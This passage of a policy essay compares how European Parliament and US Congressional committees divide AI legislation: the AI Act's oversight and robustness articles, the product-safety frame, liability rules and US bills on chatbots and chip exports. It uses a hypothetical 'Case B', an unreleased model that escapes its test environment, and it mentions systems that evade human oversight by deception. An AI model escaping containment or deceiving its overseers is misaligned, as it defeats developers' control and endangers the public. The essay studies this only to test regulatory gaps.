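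Most of this division follows the committees' mandates. ITRE's mandate explicitly includes cybersecurity and small firms, while human oversight could count as one of the ethical questions about new technology in JURI's. But the committees that represented the product and rights frames kept the articles that decide how much the law covers: the prohibitions, the scope and most of the control over classification. ITRE, the committee closest to the industrial policy frame, got technical requirements and a support measure. It had to persuade others to influence how heavily the law would burden industry.

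The amendments that the full Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, published as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), indicate what the two committees did with their articles. Given the rule on exclusive competence, the wording of Articles 14 and 15 probably came largely from JURI and ITRE. The lead committees may also have influenced it, because the rapporteurs had a duty to try to agree on texts beforehand.

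The Commission proposed in Article 14, which JURI handled, that a person overseeing a high-risk system should be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The Parliament added that the system must then halt in a safe state, and made an exception for cases in which intervening would increase the risk or harm performance. The final Act kept the safe halt but dropped the exception.

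The Commission's draft of Article 15, which ITRE handled, listed attacks that suppliers must guard against, such as data poisoning, or tampering with a system's training data. The Parliament added model poisoning, which targets ready-made components, and attacks on confidentiality. It also wanted measurement and benchmarking authorities to help produce guidance on how to test accuracy and robustness. The final Act includes the added attacks but weakens the guidance provision to an instruction that the Commission encourage benchmarks.

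These are competent improvements within the frame the committees were given, and they come closer to controlling AI than anything in the mandates. They would still do little about Case B, the unreleased model that broke out of its test environment. Article 14 gives an organisation the means to halt a high-risk system it is using. Article 15 protects such a system from attackers, but in Case B the system itself was the attacker. The committees inherited both limits from the Commission's draft, and their exclusive rights did not let them change which systems the articles applied to.

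JURI also tried to influence the rest of the law. It adopted its opinion by 17 votes to 1 on 5 September 2022, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted* reported that the text included exceptions for AI in research and for AI sold between businesses. Both exceptions concerned the law's scope, which was outside JURI's four articles, so the lead committees could reject them. The Act has no general exception for sales between businesses. It does have one for research and development, which makes it unclear whether Case B falls under the law. The Council wanted that exception too, so JURI was at most one of several causes.

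### New rules after the dispute

Members remembered the months lost to the committee dispute over the AI Act, and Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) gave the Act as an example of what a reform of the Parliament's rules was supposed to prevent. The Parliament adopted the reform in April 2024, and it took effect on 16 July, the first day of the new term.

According to Mańko's *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* (2024), the President can now refer a proposal directly to as many as three committees acting jointly. A committee or political group then has two weeks to challenge the referral, giving written reasons and proposing an alternative based on Annex VI. If there is no challenge, the referral becomes final. Otherwise, the Conference of Presidents normally decides at its next meeting and may first ask the committee chairs for advice.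 If more than three committees have a claim and none prevails, the Conference can, as a last resort, propose a temporary legislative committee for that one law, with members drawn mainly from the committees involved.

The reform also renumbered the rules, which makes the documents confusing to read. Rule 57 used to be about associated committees and is now about opinions. The 2026 report on the omnibus cites the joint procedure as Rule 59 on its cover and as Rule 58 a few pages later.

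| Subject | Rule for the AI Act | Rule since 16 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Referral by the President | 48 | 48 |
| Disputes between committees | 211 | 48 |
| Opinions of other committees | 56 | 57 |
| Associated committees | 57 | abolished |
| Joint committee procedure | 58 | 59 |
| Temporary legislative committee | none | 214 |

Committees lost exclusive competence over particular articles when the associated procedure ended. They can no longer write part of a law that they do not lead, with the partial exception of the budgets committee, whose amendments on a law's budgetary aspects go into the lead committee's report unchanged. In exchange, the current Rule 57 (European Parliament, 2025) allows a committee that gives an opinion to put amendments to the full Parliament after the lead committee has rejected them. But an amendment outside that committee's competence is now inadmissible.

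This last change affects risks that no committee's mandate mentions. To add a duty about loss of control to a law led by other committees, ITRE would first have to show that the duty belonged to industrial policy or information technology. The resulting duty, for example a cybersecurity requirement, would probably cover only part of the danger. The lead committees face no equivalent limit, so for a new kind of risk the choice of lead committee matters more than it did in 2021.

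The European Parliament (2025) lists 22 committees in its current rules, two more than in 2023, after giving defence and public health full committees of their own. More committees could now claim a law on AI and biological weapons.

### The omnibus of 2025 and 2026

On 19 November 2025, the Commission sent the Parliament the omnibus, whose best-known purpose was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The plan was for IMCO and LIBE to lead together again. On 4 December, Bertuzzi reported that two committees had challenged the arrangements (*EU parliamentary committees challenge process for AI law amendments*, 2025). Less than two weeks later, Bertuzzi reported that the Parliament had confirmed the original plan.

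The dispute over which committee would lead ended within a month of the proposal, whereas in 2021 it had taken seven months. The new deadlines probably helped, and so did the need to finish before the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, because a long dispute would have defeated the purpose of the law. Precedent also favoured a shared lead. The committees' report, which the European Parliament (2026) published in March, cites only the single market article as the legal basis, and on that basis alone the file would have gone to IMCO. LIBE still kept its half of the lead, much as King found that a committee in Congress keeps a subject once it has handled it.

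The opinions from other committees closely followed their mandates. CULT wanted safeguards for teachers' autonomy and pupils' data, and asked for attention to rightholders in the creative industries. It also opposed the Commission's plan to replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with mere encouragement. The transport committee sent a letter welcoming more road tests of automated vehicles and warning that remote supervision could move jobs out of the EU. JURI adopted its opinion by 18 votes to 6. ITRE decided on 28 January 2026 not to give an opinion, although the Commission had presented the law as relief for business. A committee with a plausible claim to a file can evidently decide that it isn't worth the effort, perhaps more readily now that it can no longer gain control of particular articles.

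IMCO and LIBE adopted their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The majority ranged from most of the Greens to the far-right groups, and six of the nine votes against came from The Left. Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* highlighted two of its changes, the postponement and the ban on "nudification" tools. CULT had asked for such a ban in its opinion twelve days before the vote.

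## How the US Congress divides AI bills among its committees

The European Parliament took seven months to assign the AI Act to committees. Congress usually assigns a bill within about a day, so sponsors who want a particular committee have to draft the bill with that committee in mind.

### How a bill reaches a committee

Rule X of the House and Rule XXV of the Senate list the subjects that belong to each standing committee. In the House, a single provision on one of those subjects can give a committee a claim to a bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, each committee with a claim receives the whole bill but should act only on its own part.

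The primary committee is the one with jurisdiction over the bill's main subject. Other committees receive the bill either at the same time, as an additional referral, or after the primary committee has reported, as a sequential referral. The Speaker always sets a deadline for a sequential referral. Once the primary committee has reported, additional committees usually get a deadline too, and they lose the bill if they miss it. The primary committee rarely has a deadline, so it can hold a bill it opposes until the two-year Congress ends, while an additional committee can usually only delay one.

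The Senate refers a bill to the committee that handles its predominant subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (2021), the predominant subject is usually the one with the most text, although any tax provision sends a bill to the Finance Committee. For example, a bill mainly about federal forests goes to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, while one mainly about private or state forests goes to Agriculture, even if it has some provisions on federal land. Sending a bill to two committees ordinarily requires every senator's consent. A senator can keep a bill out of committee by objecting at its second reading, which puts it directly on the full Senate's calendar, but it is unlikely to get floor time without the relevant committee's support.

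Under House precedent, later changes to a law are presumed to belong to the committee that produced the original bill. Even a mistaken referral gives a committee jurisdiction if nobody corrects it.

### Writing a bill for a committee

House staff may meet privately with the parliamentarian before a bill is introduced to find out which committee would receive it. Oleszek (2007), in *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes*, gives examples of how they can then word the bill so that it goes to the committee they want. They can write a telecommunications bill as an amendment to the Sherman Antitrust Act so that it goes to Judiciary, or an internet bill as an amendment to the Telecommunications Act of 1996 so that it goes to Energy and Commerce. The Agriculture Committee once received a bill on the government's power to seize private property, normally a Judiciary subject, because of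 how the bill defined a "federal economic development program". Committees often prefer to be the only one with a bill because they then control it from the first hearing to the final negotiations with the Senate.

Which committee receives an AI bill depends largely on the agency that would carry it out. A bill that gives a duty to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, normally goes to the Senate Commerce Committee or House Energy and Commerce. Bills that create new crimes or new rights to sue tend to go to the Judiciary committees. Bills that give work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, tend to go to House Science, whose mandate names the institute. The agency does not always indicate the committee, however. The Commerce Department issues export licences for chips, but neither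 commerce committee controls that subject.

A bill on the hiring tool in Case A could go to several committees. The Senate's labour committee has "Equal employment opportunity" in its mandate, and Judiciary has "Civil liberties". The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered such tools. It relied on the FTC, and the Senate sent it to Commerce.

### Which committee holds what

The mandates in the table come from the *Rules of the House of Representatives* and the *Standing Rules of the Senate*. The last column draws on the bills described below and on a guide for congressional staff that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, updated in May 2026. Some of the work it lists dates from 2024.

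| Committee | Wording of the mandate | What it has taken up on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | "Interstate commerce"; "Regulation of consumer products and services"; "Standards and measurement" | Children's use of chatbots; a federal institute for testing AI |
| House Energy and Commerce | "Consumer affairs and consumer protection"; "Interstate and foreign commerce generally" | Children online; AI in health care; electricity for data centres |
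| House Science | "National Institute of Standards and Technology"; "Scientific research, development, and demonstration" | Research; incident reporting; a testing institute |
| Senate Judiciary | "Judicial proceedings, civil and criminal, generally"; "Civil liberties" | Crimes involving chatbots; lawsuits against AI companies |
| House Judiciary | "Criminal law enforcement and criminalization"; "Patents, the Patent and Trademark Office, copyrights, and trademarks" | Copyright and other intellectual property |
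| Armed Services (both chambers) | "Common defense" | Military AI, including human control over nuclear weapons |
| House Homeland Security | "Overall homeland security policy"; the Homeland Security Department's work on "Cybersecurity" | AI and cyberattacks |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | "Government information"; homeland security, added by a 2004 resolution | The government's own purchases of AI |
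| House Foreign Affairs | "Export controls, including nonproliferation of nuclear technology and nuclear hardware" | Exports of chips and of AI systems |
| Senate Banking | "Export controls" | Chip exports; trial schemes with lighter rules for AI |

Much of this wording is decades old. The House's banking committee had jurisdiction over export controls until a reform moved them to Foreign Affairs in 1975, while the Senate left them with Banking. The banking committees in both chambers still have jurisdiction over "defense production". A bill to write the reporting duty from President Biden's 2023 order into the Defense Production Act, the statute the order relied on, would therefore probably go to these committees, which spend most of their time on banks and housing.

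No standing committee's mandate in either chamber names AI or catastrophic risk. The closest House mandates cover particular dangers, such as terrorism for Homeland Security, "Public health and quarantine" for Energy and Commerce, and emergency management for the transportation committee. The House even divides nuclear technology among committees. After the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ended in 1977, the House gave weapons to Armed Services, exports to Foreign Affairs, and research to Science, while two other committees shared the regulation of civilian reactors. Energy and Commerce did not take over civilian regulation alone until 1995.

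Committees can fill some gaps themselves, because they decide what their subcommittees cover. According to the Future of Life Institute, a House Homeland Security subcommittee handles weapons of mass destruction and threats to health security. This covers part of catastrophic risk, but no subcommittee has a similar responsibility for loss of control.

### Children and chatbots

In 2026, two Senate committees approved bills on much the same danger: chatbots that expose children to sexual material or encourage them to harm themselves.

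The first was the GUARD Act, by the Republican Josh Hawley, which the Senate referred to Judiciary. The bill's text, the U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), would require age checks and add a chapter on AI to title 18, the federal criminal code. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, reports that Judiciary approved the bill unanimously on 30 April. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to hurt themselves or others.

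Two days before that vote, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, introduced the CHATBOT Act with two Democrats and another Republican. The Senate referred it to his committee, according to the U.S. Congress' *S. 4407* (2026). eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* reports that breaches would count as unfair or deceptive acts under the FTC's founding statute, and that state attorneys general could also sue. The bill requires family accounts that let parents supervise a child's use, and parental consent before a teenager opens an account. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material, and direct suicidal minors to crisis services. By the end of August, the committee had approved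 the bill by voice vote.

As the theory predicts, two committees received bills on the same danger, and one bill used criminal law while the other used consumer law. But the sponsors, not the committees, chose these tools and wrote them into the bills before referral. Each sponsor also sat on the committee that received their bill. In the House, the parliamentarian may consider a sponsor's committee seat when referring a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*. The committee system let each senator advance a version without first settling their differences.

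The House Energy and Commerce Committee also treated AI as a consumer protection issue, but with a different result. On 5 March 2026 it passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes a bill on chatbots, according to *Houchin Bills to Protect Children from AI Dangers* (2026), from Congresswoman Houchin's office. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) reports that providers would have to disclose that a chatbot is not human and advise children to take a break after three hours. The package left out a "duty of care", which would have required platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from their design, and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, said it would leave children less safe. By late March, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the House committee's version of a separate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, was unacceptable in the Senate. The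 Senate Commerce Committee has much the same mandate over consumer protection, so mandates cannot explain that disagreement.

In June, Pallone and the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, announced a deal on protecting children online after months of talks (Reuters, *US House committee reaches bipartisan deal on social media rules for youth*, 2026). They did not publish the details.

Guthrie's committee also shows how a chair can use a frame to keep a bill out. When a subcommittee took up 18 child safety bills, it left out one by the Republican Kat Cammack, who blamed pressure from large technology companies. Guthrie replied that the bill was mainly about competition, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*.

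### The right to sue an AI company

The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, treats AI systems as products and aims to set legal standards for "advanced artificial intelligence products". The bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where both sponsors sit, although the Commerce Committee handles consumer product regulation. The referral fits the bill's remedy better than its product framing, since its main tool is a federal right to sue, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* explains, and Judiciary handles legislation on lawsuits.

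According to the bill tracker PolicySoup, the AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Companies that use an AI system would be liable if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it. In June 2026, nine months after its introduction, the bill was still in committee.

The delay could mean that the committee's members opposed the bill or that they were busy with others. The right to sue was probably not the obstacle in itself. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who knowingly make or spread them, passed the Senate in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). AI developers have much more to lose from the AI LEAD Act, which would expose them to claims over almost any harm their systems cause.

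### Chip exports

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful AI chips, the H200, to China. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of House Foreign Affairs, responded by introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress time to review and block licences for such sales, much as it can with foreign arms sales. By making the danger a matter of export licences, Mast kept the bill in his own committee. The bill would also add to the power of House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, which already oversee export controls, by assigning them the reviews. House Foreign Affairs approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, although the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed it.

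In 2025, senators put the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling to China, into the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. Armed Services leads on that bill, so the measure could get around the committee responsible for export controls. The Senate approved its version of the bill in October, but negotiators left the chip provision out of the final law.

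A bill that frames AI as an export can cover dangers that have little to do with trade. According to the Future of Life Institute, House Foreign Affairs also advanced the 2024 ENFORCE Act, which would have let the president require export licences for AI systems that threatened national security, including ones able to evade human oversight by deception. Such deception comes close to loss of control, but the bill would not have covered Case B, in which a model broke out of its developer's own test environment, because a licence would have been needed only when a system was leaving the country.

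### One law or many bills

Several House committees each work on their own provisions of a broad bill, somewhat as committees of the European Parliament did with the AI Act. The primary committee in the House can usually stop a bill by never scheduling it. JURI, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, had no such power over the AI Act, though it could rewrite the article on human oversight.

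That power covers individual bills rather than whole subjects, so sponsors in Congress can rewrite a proposal around another statute and try a different chair. Members of the European Parliament could not introduce a rival AI Act to avoid IMCO and LIBE, the Act's two lead committees. Axios reported in March 2026 that the two commerce committees would have primary jurisdiction over any AI proposal, and a spokesman for House Energy and Commerce called the committee "the tip of the spear" on AI regulation. The commerce committees may have primary jurisdiction over a general framework that overrides state laws, but the GUARD Act, the AI LEAD Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act all went to other committees.

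This arrangement makes broad laws harder to pass, particularly in the House, where each added subject can bring in another committee. The White House framework that Axios described covered child safety, communities, creators and censorship, as well as preemption. Its provisions on creators' copyright alone would give House Judiciary a claim. Sponsors therefore have good reason to write narrower bills that one friendly committee can handle. Such bills work best for harms with a visible victim and an existing statute to amend. The data centre bills fit this pattern. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose mandate has included energy regulation since 1981, listed several bills on electricity costs and the power grid, and one on AI data centres, for a July session, according to its *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026).

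A danger that no committee's written mandate mentions can reach a committee more easily in Congress than in the European Parliament. Any member of Congress can write a bill about it, and the parliamentarian will find a committee for the bill. The mandate over "interstate and foreign commerce generally" is broad enough to cover almost anything a company sells. But the chair then has to choose the bill over the many others waiting in the committee.

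## AI regulated as a product

IMCO, the internal market committee that shared the lead on the AI Act, knows product law well. Under the AI Act, as under product law generally, someone has a duty to address a danger only if it passes several legal tests, each of which excludes some harms.

### A law about trade

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Parliament and the Council harmonise national rules so that the single market works. They must show that national rules differ, or soon will, in ways that would hinder trade, even when the danger they want to address is serious. In 2021 the Commission argued that some governments were already considering their own AI rules, so a company selling across the EU might face different rules in each country.

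Article 114 also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when it proposes rules on health, safety, the environment or consumers. Fundamental rights are not on that list, and no treaty article gives the EU a general power to legislate on them. The AI Act protects them mainly under Article 114, the EU's power to legislate for the internal market. Article 16, on personal data, is the legal basis for only a few provisions, such as the limits on facial recognition by police.

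This first filter lets through nearly any harm from something on sale, because national governments might regulate it differently. Harms from systems that are not traded are harder to include, and national security is excluded because the EU treaties leave it to member states.

Article 114 left the drafters a choice of method, and they chose the New Legislative Framework. Before 1985, European product laws spelled out the technical details, and ministers could spend years agreeing on a single law. Since then, the laws have set only "essential requirements", and private standards bodies have worked out how to meet them. A 2008 reform added common rules for testing bodies, inspections and the CE mark, which a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets the requirements.

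### What the system is for

Product rules depend on what a product is for, since a kitchen knife and a toy knife need different rules. The AI Act bases this on a system's "intended purpose". According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this is the use that the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. What a company writes about its system therefore has a large effect on its legal duties.

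Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a recruiter might accept a ranking without reading the CVs. The definition fits less well when a system does something that nobody asked for. Such behaviour counts at best as an error or a fault, which the rules on robustness cover.

General-purpose models fit the EU AI Act's product framework worst. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that the framework's mechanisms presuppose specific uses, so the most powerful models could have escaped them. Legislators added separate duties for models with systemic risk, outside the usual product scheme.

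The next filter is whether a system is high-risk, which Article 6 defines in two ways. The system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the laws in Annex I and already needs an outside body's approval. Or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

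Annex I of the AI Act covers physical injury from products that older laws already regulated, and Annex III covers unfair treatment in the settings it names. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely adult dependent on it is not classed as high-risk, though it might break the Act's ban on manipulation. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) describes Annex III's closed list as a choice in favour of innovation.

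The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. These criteria are closely related to loss of control, but the Commission cannot use them to add a ninth area.

A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this decision and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on the classification by February 2026 and produced a draft in May. As datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out, the guidelines are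 not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say.

The 2026 omnibus amended the AI Act so that software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The risk that a factory robot will crush a worker is therefore still regulated, but under machinery law.

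### What the provider must do

Articles 8 to 15 require the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give customers usable instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and security.

Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, largely determines which risks the Act regulates. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Providers must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but only those that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Article 9 therefore tends to exclude harms that come from many systems at once. If every bank in a country buys the same credit-scoring program, a person refused by one bank will be refused by all of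 them, and the developer can do little to prevent this by redesigning the program.

After taking measures to reduce risk, a provider may sell the system if the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgment, but in practice it is usually the provider. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

The focus on the manufacturer has another drawback. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias also has individual and organisational causes, which providers do not control. If an employer allows recruiters forty seconds per CV, the recruiters will trust almost any ranking tool too much. The employer must assign competent people to oversee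 the tool, but the duty to help them stay aware of automation bias falls on the provider.

### Standards, certificates and inspectors

Most of these requirements are too general to test. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards in ten areas.

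Standards can address a harm if engineers can turn it into a measurement or a procedure. Lewis and colleagues doubt that this will work well for rights. Writing standards takes years, so most participants come from large multinational companies, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. The European committee can adopt international standards, but the international bodies do not let their standards refer to any region's laws or values. Standards bodies have usually published only non-binding reports on ethical questions. People also had to buy their documents until the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards. In early 2025, the Commission and the standards bodies were still negotiating over what that ruling meant.

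Conformity assessment, the check before sale, is strictest where a product can injure someone. AI in a medical device goes through the procedure the device already needs, which involves an outside body. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. Companies therefore largely assess risks to rights themselves.

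Inspectors can later check a company's claim that its system complies. National market surveillance authorities may demand documents and copies of a system's code, order corrections, take the system off the market and impose fines. Since July 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had this role for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms. It can enter business premises and impose payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply.

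The Act defines "serious incident" broadly, to include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. But providers of AI systems must report these incidents only if the system is high-risk and already on the market, so the earlier filters still determine which systems' incidents must be reported to the authorities. Providers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

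### Bias as a product defect

Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that the Act combines two traditions, product safety and fundamental rights protection, and that the combination can fail if it ignores their structural differences. They use three ideas from research on law and technology: the pacing problem (technology changes faster than law), the regulatory lens (how regulators view a technology shapes their rules), and institutional path dependence (institutions tend to continue as they began). An earlier version (Almada and Petit, 2022) also contains the phrase "a mismatch between means and ends".

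Product safety law looks at all users together and accepts some harm. A lawnmower that injures a few people every year is still legal if the manufacturer has reduced the danger enough. Rights law starts with one person. A court asks, normally after the event, whether an interference with that person's right served a legitimate aim and was proportionate. Grozdanovski and De Cooman's *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* makes a related point about the 2021 proposal, which dealt with violations of rights that are hard to quantify, whereas earlier risk laws dealt with measurable physical harm.

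Before the AI Act, no law under the EU's New Legislative Framework for products tried to protect fundamental rights in general, although a 2014 directive on radio equipment already provided for privacy safeguards. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore goes slightly too far in calling the Act's reference to fundamental rights unprecedented in such laws.

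Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative".

Suppose the hiring tool in Case A ranks 500 men and 500 women with equivalent records, and puts 60 men and 40 women in its top hundred. The men's success rate is 12% and the women's is 8%, or two-thirds of the men's. After the provider rebalances its data, 53 men and 47 women reach the top hundred, and the women's rate is 89% of the men's. In terms of product safety this is a success because the risk is smaller. If the result meets the threshold that the provider set before testing, as Article 9 requires, the provider can call the remaining risk acceptable.

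Equality law raises different questions. If the tool still marks down CVs that mention a women's football club, the employer is probably treating applicants differently because of their sex, and cannot excuse that by showing that the effect is small. If the tool prefers unbroken careers, the employer has to show that this criterion serves a legitimate aim and is necessary. The 89% figure does not settle either question. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination, but EU law has no such threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable.

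Representative data will not by itself prevent discrimination. Records from a firm that hired mostly men may represent its past hiring perfectly, and a system trained on them may learn to favor men.

But the product rule also requires someone to look for bias before anyone applies for a job and to record what they find, which equality law rarely does. A woman ranked 140th seldom learns that a program ranked her, so she has no basis for a complaint. Article 10 also refers directly to prohibited discrimination, which makes the legal standard part of the technical one. The omnibus has made checking somewhat easier by letting more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias. Sex is not legally classed as sensitive data, so the provider in Case A could have checked for sex bias without this change.

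Almada and Petit's argument therefore holds for part of Article 10. Framing AI as a product works well for getting a company to notice bias, but it provides no way to determine how much bias is too much. The provider or a standards committee makes that decision, and the applicant has no role in it.

### Compensation

Compensation for harm caused by AI comes under liability law, not the AI Act. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the new rules cover products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

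The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after sale if it still controls the product through updates.

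The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. According to its recitals, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim. The directive therefore provides no compensation for some harms that the AI Act aims to prevent.

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have helped with some of these. It covered fault-based claims for any damage that national law recognises. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* treats the two proposals together as the Commission's attempt to clarify which AI harms the law of damages should recognise.

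The Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI) led on the AI Liability Directive because its mandate covers civil law. Its rapporteur, Axel Voss, wanted to keep the proposal, but the rapporteur for the internal market committee's opinion called it premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the text because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

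The civil law committee seems to have thought a legal remedy was missing, while the product committee thought another rule was unnecessary. Their mandates explain only part of this disagreement. The two rapporteurs also came from different political groups, many governments in the Council were unenthusiastic, and the Commission had just made cutting regulation a priority.

### Suing or licensing in the United States

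In the US, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, Durbin and Hawley's bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee, would settle the question for AI. It also covers more kinds of harm than the European directive, including financial and reputational injury. A rejected applicant who lost income because of a biased tool might have a claim under the bill but would have none under the directive.

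In October 2026 a House Democrat also published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate plan for "catastrophic" risks.

The prospect of paying damages can make a company careful, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth. A developer whose model caused mass casualties would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, some of whom would be dead. Lawsuits therefore give developers too little incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

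Licensing is the other American version of the product frame. Regulators must approve a new medicine or aircraft type before anyone can sell it, and an agency could review AI models in the same way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. That September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of the most capable models. Congress has not enacted it.

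Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, returned to the comparison after the 2026 elections. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports an interview in which he said "We have regulations before an airplane can go into service" and asked which safeguards AI should have. These were remarks, not a bill. They also show a difficulty with the comparison, because Hickenlooper was worried about machines "reinventing themselves" outside their permitted domain, which can happen in a laboratory long before any model goes into service.

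### A model that nobody has sold

The European steps treat the hiring tool and the escaped model in Case B very differently.

| Step | Case A: hiring tool that ranks women lower | Case B: unreleased model that breaks out of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Article 114 | Passes: companies sell such tools across borders | Weak link: there is nothing to trade yet |
| Intended purpose | Ranking job applicants | None declared to customers |
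| Classification | High-risk, under employment | No use on the list |
| Requirements | Bias checks, logs, human oversight | None from the high-risk rules |
| Conformity assessment | The provider's own check | None |
| Market surveillance | Authorities can demand documents and order withdrawal | No product to withdraw |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | No claim for discrimination alone | No claim: the model was not on the market, and the victim is a business |

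Case B fails at almost every step because the company decides what a model is for and when to sell it, and it may make both decisions after training has already given the model the ability to break into other computers.

For most goods, sale is a sensible trigger for regulation. Until it is sold, an untested lawnmower endangers only the factory staff, whom workplace law protects. But a model on a networked computer can affect the public while it is still a prototype. The Act also covers a provider's "own use" of a system, but that coverage also depends on an intended purpose. The Act's exemption for research and testing may exclude Case B regardless.

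Defenders of the product frame can reply that product law can apply before a sale. Under American drug law, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory results and trial plan before testing a new medicine on people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. An aircraft prototype needs special permission to fly, and the regulator follows the test programme for years before certifying the design. European law has similar rules for both. The AI Act already does this in part, since its data rules apply to training and it requires testing during development. The weakness is that these duties apply only if the provider eventually markets the system or puts it into service.

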